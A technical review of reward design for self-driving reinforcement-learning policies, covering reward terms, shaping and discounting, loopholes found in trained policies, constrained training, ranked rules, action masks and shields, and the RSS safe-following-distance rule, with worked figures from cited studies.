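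The same summed reward can work in one simulator and fail in another. In early CARLA trials, it made driving worse, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for speed, comfort and time to collision. On nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and may be hit by a replayed car if it stops, so the policy soon learns to keep moving.

### Sparse rewards

Cornelisse and colleagues use the sparse reward from the left-turn example, which gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It has almost nothing to tune and few loopholes. But the policy gets no feedback until one of those events happens, so it needs a lot of training to learn which earlier actions mattered. Nine-second scenes and 20 billion training steps make that manageable.

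The larger problem is that the reward leaves much of the car's behavior unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a car could satisfy it by driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a similarly simple reward and tested it on nuPlan's Val14 scenes among IDM cars. It made good progress but scored only 67 overall, compared with 92 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. Its comfort score was 39 out of 100, compared with 95 for PDM-Closed. On a harder set of scenes called interPlan, it scored 61 for driving in the correct direction, while PDM-Closed scored 100.

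Designers can add a reward term for each missing driving convention, as Gigaflow's did. Cornelisse and colleagues, who count nine tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, instead kept the sparse reward and added a small amount of human driving data to supply the conventions.

### Shaping, discounting and the end of the drive

Some choices outside the formula affect the policy as much as the formula does. One is *shaping*, which means adding small rewards along the way to guide the policy toward a distant goal. A particular kind of shaping is harmless. Let Φ(s) measure how promising a situation is, for example minus the remaining distance, and let the extra reward at each step be γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). Over a drive of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

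Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero wherever a drive ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). The car's actions can't change this total, so the best policy stays the same. Most shaping in driving rewards doesn't take this form. The Tartu reward for facing along the lane builds up for as long as the car stays on the road, and Roach's speed reward built up while the car waited at traffic lights.

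Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor γ to encourage earlier arrival, because nothing in CaRL's reward formula does. Since γ applies per step, its effect depends on how many steps the simulator takes each second. With γ = 0.99, a delay of ten seconds reduces the value of a reward by 63% at ten steps a second, but by only 39% at the five steps a second used in DriveRL.

Ending the drive at a crash also penalizes the car, because it loses all future reward, and this loss is usually larger than the explicit crash penalty. Under CaRL's reward, for example, a car driving a 1.5-kilometre route at 10 m/s, with ten steps a second, earns 0.067 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth about 0.067 / (1 − 0.99) = 6.7. If it crashes, it loses that 6.7 plus the explicit penalty T, which is only 1.

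The penalty for a collision shrinks when the car has little future reward left to lose. nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and once it has finished, it has no more reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that their policies learned to make quick progress in these scenes and were worse at avoiding collisions, so they added a constant bonus for every step.

If future rewards are negative, a policy can gain by ending the drive early. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors, in which an obstacle blocks a car that loses a little reward for each step it waits. With a loss of 0.01 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, waiting indefinitely gives a total reward of −1. If a crash gives −0.5 and ends the drive, the policy will learn to crash. Designers can raise the crash penalty, but when rewards are summed, other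 terms can still outweigh any finite penalty, which is one argument for adding hard limits outside the reward.

Tartu's simulated drives stop after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so Sisask and colleagues add the value network's estimate of the reward that would have followed. Without this estimate, the policy would learn as if nothing after the cutoff mattered.

### Giving every driver its own weights

If the reward weights are fixed, developers who choose them badly have to train the policy again. *Reward conditioning* lets them choose the weights after training. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws a random set of weights w for each driver and uses them to calculate that driver's reward. The network receives w along with the observation, so the policy becomes π(a | o, w), and training raises the average return over the weights it might receive. One network thus learns to drive in many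 ways, and developers select one by setting w.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this approach in Gigaflow, where one network controls every road user, and the other groups described here adopted it from them. Some simulated drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's reward weights, so each has to cope with neighbours it cannot predict. Each driver is rewarded only for its own driving.

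For testing, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) fixes the weights at a single "careful-driver" setting, while Sisask and colleagues set all of theirs to the maximum. Based on the ranges from which the Tartu simulator draws its weights, only about one driver in three million would have all six adjustable weights in the top tenth of their ranges. The tested policy therefore relies heavily on what the network learned from drivers with quite different weights.

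Random weights do not guarantee different driving, so Sisask and colleagues checked, using the last tenth of a training run. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1. By chance, such a driver would be in only 19% of pairs. The comparison is sharper when split by pair:

| Collision weights of the two drivers | Expected share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to an average pair |
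|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| One below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

The weights clearly changed how often drivers crashed. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that one careful driver can only do so much to prevent crashes. Part of the difference in crash rates may come from another of their rules, under which a crash ends the drive only for a driver whose weight is 0.5 or more, so reckless drivers stay on the road and can crash again.

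Drivers with a low penalty weight for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but those with a weight above 0.25 all avoided it equally well. Since the weights are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, about three-quarters of drivers behaved alike in this respect. Lane position followed the weights more closely. Each driver has a preferred offset from the lane centre, up to 0.3 metres either way, and cars kept close to it except at the far right, where the road edge may have left too little room.

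Distelzweig and colleagues did a similar check with ten weights, comparing an aggressive, a normal and a cautious setting of one network among IDM cars. The aggressive setting crashed most, and the other two crashed equally rarely. A style's name is a poor guide to passenger comfort, since the cautious setting was less comfortable than the normal one. Its low speed limit and wide safety margin made it brake and adjust its speed often.

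Reward conditioning makes training harder because the network must learn many ways of driving, when developers may want only one. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports that Gigaflow-style conditioning on three reward weights lowered the goal score from 99.29% to 94.70%. Jaeger and colleagues compared their nuPlan-tuned policy with Gigaflow on Val14, where IDM controlled the surrounding cars. Their policy scored 93.1 after 1 billion training steps and Gigaflow scored 93.8 after 1 trillion, though the total computing was similar because Gigaflow's simulator is so fast. Distelzweig and colleagues add that conditioning does not remove the need for tuning, because someone still has to choose the ranges from which the simulator draws the weights.

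### Learning the reward from human driving

Researchers can also infer the reward from recordings of human driving, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The algorithm looks for a reward under which the recorded driving would be a good choice. Abouelazm and colleagues describe versions that learn the whole reward, the separate terms or only the weights. All of them need a lot of computing power and varied data.

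*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model, already trained on human driving, to reward simulated drivers for human-like behaviour while they practise among copies of themselves. The resulting policies performed competitively with the best imitation-learning policies. However, running the model alongside the simulator slows training. Cornelisse and colleagues note that an earlier project of this kind, which tied self-play to a model trained on 500,000 Waymo scenes, stopped at 1 billion steps largely because that model took so much computation to run.

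## Checking the reward for faults

Some faults in a reward appear only after a policy has trained on it for days, but many can be found before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks, most of which need only the formula and a few imagined drives. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

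| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does shaping change which policy is best? | A penalty for every lane change discourages moving away from a driver who is swerving. |
| Does the reward rank drives as people would? | Under a reward for the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. |
| Does it accept only reasonable risks? | A car gains by setting off even if one trip in six will end in a crash. |
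| Does it have loopholes? | A car collects the reward for progress again and again by driving in circles. |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | With no comfort term, harsh braking costs nothing. |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair bills both charge for the same dent. |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | The weights suit the algorithm used for tuning, which then wins comparisons with other algorithms. |
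| Is the description complete? | A paper gives the formula but leaves out the discount factor. |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten had published its full reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. Knox's team had to ask the other nine groups for the missing details.

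Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for overtaking or steering straight. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or showed that it was harmless. The practice has continued, and Delavari and colleagues found that reward terms in CARLA studies include a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

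All eight groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process unusually openly. The researchers first gave speed a large weight, and the cars accelerated until they crashed. With a lower weight, the cars learned to change lanes to avoid crashing, but then kept switching between empty lanes, so the researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

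Each of these changes fixed a behaviour that the designers happened to see in one simulator with one algorithm. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may work badly elsewhere. They accept changes that reflect a better understanding of what the designers want, and changes to a shaping term kept separate from the true reward. They found no disastrous loopholes in the published rewards, and suspect that trial and error had already removed the obvious ones.

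### Crashing, standing still and arriving

Knox and colleagues use three imagined trips to test how a reward function ranks drives. In the first, the car arrives. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank arriving first and crashing last. The test adds up the undiscounted reward for each trip and checks whether the totals give the same order.

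The CARLA reward of Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted up to 2 points for entering the other lane and 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car. On a 1-kilometre route, arriving earns about 1,003 points, crashing halfway 501 and standing still 0. A policy trained on this reward would score higher by crashing halfway on every trip than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate these totals for nine rewards, and in seven of them crashing scored higher than standing still.

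For the other two they asked how much crash risk the reward would accept. Let p be the probability of arriving at which driving and standing still are worth the same:

G(still) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two rewards came from a study of junctions with blocked views. It gave −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Standing still until the 20-second limit totals −1, crossing in four seconds totals 0.8, and crashing halfway totals −10.1. Then

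p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The car gains by driving even if about one attempt in six ends in a crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. Under the other reward, the strictest of the nine, the car would still gain by driving if it crashed about once every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this rate is 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because both rewards were for short, difficult stretches of road and the human figures cover all driving, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

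One reason designers keep the collision penalty low is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, so under a heavy penalty it may just stand still and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that the right penalty should not depend on how bad the current policy is. They suggest raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value, or starting from a policy that can already drive.

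Someone still has to choose the true value. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. They knew of no driving policy trained this way.

In a 2024 survey of the field, Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward other than these checks. They thought the checks were hard to apply because nobody can work out by hand everything a reward might encourage on a busy street. As a starting point, they suggested using programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations and watching what a policy does in them.

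### What a crash costs in the Tartu reward

The same arithmetic works for the reward Sisask and colleagues wrote for Tartu. With the highest collision weight, hitting another car at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of 2.0 and ends the drive. If the car still had eight waypoints to reach, it loses another 2.0, for a total loss of 4.0.

Suppose that forcing a way through a gap in traffic would gain the car one extra waypoint, worth 0.25. If p is the added risk of a crash, the manoeuvre pays when

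4.0 · p < 0.25, or p < 6.25%

If a crash would also lose the extra waypoint, the limit is 0.25 / 4.25, or 5.9%. With only one waypoint left, a crash reduces the total reward by 2.25 and the limit rises to 11%.

In Knox's three trips, reaching eight waypoints earns 2.0, standing still earns 0, and crashing halfway at 10 m/s earns 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. The reward ranks the trips correctly, but the break-even probability of success, p, is only one third, so a car gains reward on average by setting off even if it crashes on nearly two trips out of three.

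These figures leave out discounting and the small terms for comfort and lane position. Discounting makes the reward more tolerant of risk because it reduces the value of the waypoints a car would miss by crashing. With γ = 0.99 and waypoints five seconds apart, the eight waypoints are worth about 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the 6.25% limit becomes about 9.5%. The small terms matter less, since even at full weight they give a car standing in its lane for 40 seconds only about 0.1.

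The 6% limit is the largest crash risk worth taking for one waypoint, not the share of manoeuvres in which the trained policy crashes. A car that can reach the same waypoint safely by waiting two seconds has almost nothing to gain from any risk. Gigaflow's reward is more lenient. Its penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is at most 4 and a waypoint is worth 1, so the penalty equals at most four waypoints instead of eight. Yet Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents when their policy drives among copies of itself. The calculation matters most in heavy traffic, where a safe gap may never come. The Tartu reward then gives a car a reason to take a risky one.

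### Where the Tartu policies lost points

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks and tested both in CARLA. *Deep Sets* summarises each kind of object by taking the largest values across all objects of that kind, and the *Transformer* uses attention. The table gives their driving scores out of 100 on three sets of routes, with the share of the route completed in brackets.

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
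|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

On LAV, the Transformer finished 80% of the route, but deductions for infractions, mostly at red lights and stop signs, cut its score by about two thirds. Crashes did not cause its low scores. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, with 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision across the three sets.

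The Tartu policies also left the planned route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Some got stuck while overtaking. The policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, and both braked and did not move again.

Several differences from Gigaflow could explain the gap:

- **Size.** Gigaflow's policy and value network have about 3 million parameters each. Each Tartu network does both jobs with about 600,000. Sisask and colleagues name larger models as one way forward, although size made little difference in their own early trials.
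- **Experience.** Deep Sets trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57. Gigaflow had 9,500.
- **Maps.** Gigaflow trained on distorted copies of CARLA's own towns. The Tartu policies had only seen Tartu, and sometimes stopped in the middle of tight CARLA turns that they had room to finish.
- **Stop signs.** The Tartu reward has no penalty for ignoring them. Gigaflow's may have one, since the main text of the paper mentions it, but the formula in the appendix covers only red lights. Gigaflow's policy ran almost no stop signs.

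No experiment has varied these one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The infractions are easier to explain because Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of them and sorted them by cause.

### When training and testing use different rules

In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations examined for the Transformer, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed to red. The policy was following the Tartu simulator's rule, on which it had trained. That rule penalises a car if any part of it is touching the stop line while the light is red, whereas CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has passed the line.

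When the reward and the test apply different rules, violations cluster in one narrow situation, while the policy drives sensibly in similar ones. The fix is to make the two rules agree, which can mean changing the test, since benchmarks have faults too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 16% of Gigaflow's CARLA infractions to imprecise checks for red lights and stop signs. For a policy that will drive on real streets, the reward should match local traffic law.

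Designers sometimes make training differ from testing on purpose. Red lights in Gigaflow last at most 10 seconds, although CARLA's can last much longer. Gigaflow keeps them short because it discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything that follows by about 3%, and a 60-second wait by about 18%. For a driver expecting three more waypoints, those waits reduce the expected return by about 0.10 and 0.54. If its penalty for running a red light is 0.3, it gets a higher return by waiting at the short light but running the long one. With short lights in training, only drivers with very small penalties learn to run red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

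### A loophole at the stop line

In the other 16% of the red-light violations, about 18 cases, the Transformer drove around the stop line. Stop lines in the Tartu simulator cover only the lanes that enter the junction, so the car could use the oncoming lane to enter on red without a penalty.

Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole by taking a drive with the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. The table applies this test to a car facing a 10-second red light, the longest in the Tartu simulator. It assumes full weights, eight waypoints ahead at five-second intervals, and no risk of a crash.

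| Choice | Cost with γ = 0.99 | Cost with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Cross the stop line on red | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spend one second in the oncoming lane | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With γ = 0.99, going around the line loses the least reward. With γ = 0.999, waiting loses less for a driver with full weights. But half of the simulated drivers have a wrong-way weight below 0.0025, so their penalty for a second in the oncoming lane is less than 0.025, and they gain by going around the line with either discount factor. One network learns to drive for all of them, so this behavior may have carried over to the careful weights used in testing. Gigaflow models its lights in nearly the same way, but its policy ran very few of them, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

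*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such exploits into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by a gap in the simulated world, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. This exploit could belong to either group, so there are two ways to repair it. Sisask and colleagues propose changing the reward by adding an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light. The other way is to fix the simulator by extending the stop line across the whole road.

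The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* stops a car as soon as it runs a red light, but a car that goes around the line never triggers this rule. A harsher penalty for crossing the line would not help, because it would make going around relatively more attractive.

### Missing terms

Sisask and colleagues also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car drove through a junction with no other vehicles, or none it had to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to avoid collisions at junctions, but it received no reward for stopping at an empty one.

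The designers had left the term out on purpose because their map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there. They treated every stop or yield line as a yield line, and would need to correct the map before they could add a penalty. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a newer self-play simulator with one possible check. A car must stay below a set speed for a certain time before it can cross the line without a penalty.

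To test yielding, the Tartu team built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenarios, although the side-road car should have yielded every time. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the scenarios again. Only one outcome changed, so the policy was deciding who went first without using the lines.

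It was also inconsistent with pedestrians. In 64 scenarios with someone waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped for them in 39%. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

A policy can learn a behaviour that its reward has no term for. The Tartu reward has no term for turning lanes, yet the policy moved into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 scenarios, although for left turns it did so only one to three seconds beforehand. It probably learned this from the collision penalty alone, because turning from the wrong lane means cutting across other cars. It can't learn who should go first from that penalty, because two cars avoid a collision equally well whichever one gives way. Tests like the 63 junctions are therefore necessary, since a count of collisions would not have revealed any fault.

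### Rules that are hard to write as rewards

To penalise a car for failing to yield, a program has to determine who had priority and whether the other driver slowed down because of the car or for some other reason, such as an upcoming turn. Delavari and colleagues list one approximation from CARLA studies, the time between one car leaving the shared part of a junction and the other arriving. This measures how close the two cars came but doesn't show which of them should have waited.

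Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing a car for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, which a simulator can easily detect. For yielding between cars, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

People can also judge a drive without being able to write down the rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such judgements to correct a handwritten reward. A policy trains on the reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then changes the reward only for steps that the original reward wrongly scored as good. At the Tartu junctions, that could mean lowering only the reward for pulling out in front of a car with priority.

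Some bad behaviour remains even when the reward discourages it. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, found that a well-trained self-play policy fails mostly by running out of time, because it keeps yielding or gets into a deadlock. More of the same training tends to repeat these failures. Their method uses the value network's predictions to pick an earlier moment in the failed drive, then has the same policy try again from there with five sets of reward weights, from cautious to aggressive.

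The method counts an attempt as a success only if the car reaches its goal in time without crashing, leaving the road, or causing another vehicle to have a new or earlier accident. It does not compare attempts by their rewards, because each set of reward weights produces a different scale. After a success, it repeats the attempt with different random draws, to rule out luck, and trains the policy to drive that way under its normal weights.

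Wei and colleagues took a policy trained for 100 billion steps and trained it for 1 billion more. Its scores improved in all eight kinds of simulated traffic they tested, and many timeouts disappeared. Switching the original policy to an aggressive setting did not achieve the same balance between finishing drives and avoiding accidents.

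## Adding safety constraints

A collision penalty discourages crashes but does not cap their risk. Making the Tartu penalty ten times as large would lower the maximum crash risk worth taking to reach one waypoint from about 6% to about 1%, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

A penalty also acts only during training. Nothing enforces it afterwards, and the policy may behave differently on unfamiliar streets. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained ten policies on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. The reward penalised any action after which the cars could no longer all brake to a stop without hitting each other or the lane boundary. With no other safeguard, the cars collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map where their policy had trained and 0.59 times per kilometre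 on the other.

Designers can set an actual limit by changing the training objective, ranking the goals, restricting the actions, or adding a separate check on the vehicle.

### A budget for the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps crashes out of the reward and counts them separately as a *cost*. As Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, training then maximises the expected return J_R while the expected total cost J_C stays at or below a limit d:

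maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Most methods turn this into a single formula, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The multiplier λ is the current price of cost and is never negative. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and adjusting the price, with a step size η:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) )

Suppose a drive has a cost of 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01. If 3% of drives end in a collision and η is 10, λ rises by 0.2 in that round. It keeps rising until the collision rate falls to 1%. If the rate drops below 1%, λ falls and the policy can drive more boldly. The designer chooses a collision rate, and training finds the λ that produces it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) sets its limits as permitted rates of violation.

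The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the cost measures severity, with 1 for a scraped mirror and 100 for a fatal crash. A policy that scrapes a mirror on one drive in 100 and a policy that kills someone on one drive in 10,000 both have an average cost of 0.01 per drive, so they meet the same budget. Oh et al. (2025) object to average budgets for this reason in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

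Rare events also make the multiplier erratic. If a policy crashes on one drive in 10,000 and the budget allows one in 100,000, about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 drives contain no crash. Each of those batches lowers λ slightly, even though the policy crashes ten times as often as the budget allows. A batch with one crash raises λ by about a hundred times as much as a crash-free batch lowers it.

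One remedy is to give λ a separate value in each situation, so that safe driving on an empty road cannot offset danger at a junction. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one such method, Feasible Actor Critic. Other methods limit the average cost over only the worst drives. Policies also tend to pick actions whose cost the network has underestimated. To counter this, Li and colleagues train several networks to predict the range of possible costs and discard the lowest predictions.

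Constrained training has a mixed record in driving tasks. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian version of PPO oscillated during training. Raising the starting value of λ from 4 to 6 worsened path tracking without significantly improving safety, though each method had only one training run. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested three other constrained methods on a racing benchmark with a cost budget of 25. On the two harder levels, all three went over budget, with costs as high as 133, and their returns fell to 0.4 or less. They were trained for only a million steps, which is very few for a driving policy.

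One difficulty is that the cost in driving benchmarks usually appears only when a collision happens. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to give an earlier warning by adding scores from a model that compares images with text descriptions. In the densest traffic on the largest map of the MetaDrive simulator, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. On a racing task, however, they found no evidence that the scores anticipated collisions, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. They also warn that a low cost can favour policies that make little progress.

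### Putting the goals in order

A budget still allows the policy to trade crashes for progress up to the limit, but ranking the goals rules out that trade. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly a drive breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. When the rules form a single list, the car compares two possible drives on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ and chooses the one that breaks it less.

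Suppose a car meets an obstacle too late to stop. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double line into an empty lane. The collision rule ranks above the lane rule, so the car swerves. If an oncoming car is in the other lane, both choices end in a collision. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A comfort rule at the bottom matters only when two possible drives are equal under all the higher rules, so the car will brake as hard as it must to avoid a collision.

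The right order of the rules can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving with ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road rules and drive against the flow of traffic. Censi and colleagues think national regulators should ideally set the priorities after public debate.

Ranking goals strictly causes trouble when a network estimates how well each action serves each goal. The estimates are noisy, so two actions almost never tie on safety, and the lower-ranked goals almost never affect the choice. A car could wait at a junction indefinitely for a negligible gain in clearance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats two actions as equal on a goal when their scores differ by less than a set tolerance. It ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

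They trained this policy in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights, and compared it with one trained on a weighted sum of the same terms. The table shows the results at three junctions not used to train either policy. Traffic density is the number of road users as a share of the maximum the simulator allowed.

| Traffic density | Collision rate, weighted sum | Collision rate, ranked | Route progress, weighted sum | Route progress, ranked |
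|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 55.8% | 68.8% |

The ranked policy crashed less and got further than the weighted-sum policy. It still crashed in more than a third of drives in the densest traffic, because ranking collisions first does not help when the network mispredicts which action will cause one. Doubling the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the collision rate in the densest traffic to 51.2%, almost as high as with the weighted sum.

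### Masks and shields

Designers can also restrict the actions themselves. A *mask* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019), a model of the traffic gives the probability P(s, a) of reaching the goal safely after taking action a in situation s. The policy may choose only from

{ a : P(s, a) > threshold }

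If no action passes, the car takes the one with the highest probability. Masks suit policies that choose from a short list of actions. A policy that can output any value for steering and braking usually needs a *shield*, also called a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action or a fallback such as full braking.

Masks and shields both depend on a definition of "unsafe". The mask in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) clips planned paths to avoid obstacles detected by lidar, but treats every obstacle as stationary. The shield in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) considers every position the other cars could reach while obeying traffic rules. Guarding against more possibilities also blocks more actions that would have been safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) acknowledges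 that its mask may make the policy suboptimal for this reason.

A poorly designed mask or shield can fail at both safety and progress. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods in CARLA. A masked policy kept stopping suddenly, travelled less than a third as far as a Lagrangian one and had a collision rate of 0.408, compared with about 0.26 for ordinary PPO. A shielded policy drove fast, crashed after about 93 steps and completed only 7% of its route. The paper's proposed method, which expresses rules about the order of events in a formal logic and adds violations to the cost, had the lowest collision rate, 0.143. A shield that allows such an early crash is checking the wrong things, so the result is weak evidence against shields in general.

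### A safe following distance

The best-known definition of unsafe driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. They point out that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them all from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. It has five rules:

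- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid any crash that the car can avoid without causing another.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rules turn safety into conditions a program can check, with a mathematical proof that a car meeting them avoids collisions.

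For the first rule, suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. The minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at bᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

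If two cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the rear car reaches 15.4 m/s before it starts to brake.

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response time | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Rear car, while braking | 29.65 | 14.82 |
| Front car, while braking | 12.08 | 12.08 |
| Safe gap | 24.9 | 10.1 |

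Changing one assumption cuts the gap by more than half. If every car were 4.6 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane could carry about 1,700 cars an hour with the longer gap and 3,400 with the shorter one. In dense traffic, a gap of 25 metres leaves plenty of room for another driver to pull in. RSS then requires the car to brake until it restores a safe gap, and another driver may pull into the new space.

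With the shorter gap of 10.1 metres, a car whose worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s² will, in the worst case, hit the car in front at a closing speed of about 10 m/s. The proof is still valid, but the car no longer meets its assumptions. Assuming the worst about everything isn't practical either, because the safe gap with gentle braking would be 37 metres if the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because these determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

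### A shield in dense traffic

Xu and colleagues tested a shield at their roundabout with 16 cars and at their intersection with 12. They deliberately used ten policies from early in training that collided often. Ten times a second, each car broadcasts its position, speed and route. The shield checks whether the cars would keep a small clearance if the car took its proposed action for one step and all the cars then braked to a stop along their routes. If so, it allows the action. Otherwise it looks for the closest action that passes, and if it finds none, the car brakes. Each approved action leaves every car with a way to stop safely, so there is always at least one safe option at the next step.

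| Type of shield | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Fallbacks to braking per 1,000 car-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Looks one step ahead (best of five) | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Replaces unsafe actions with braking | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
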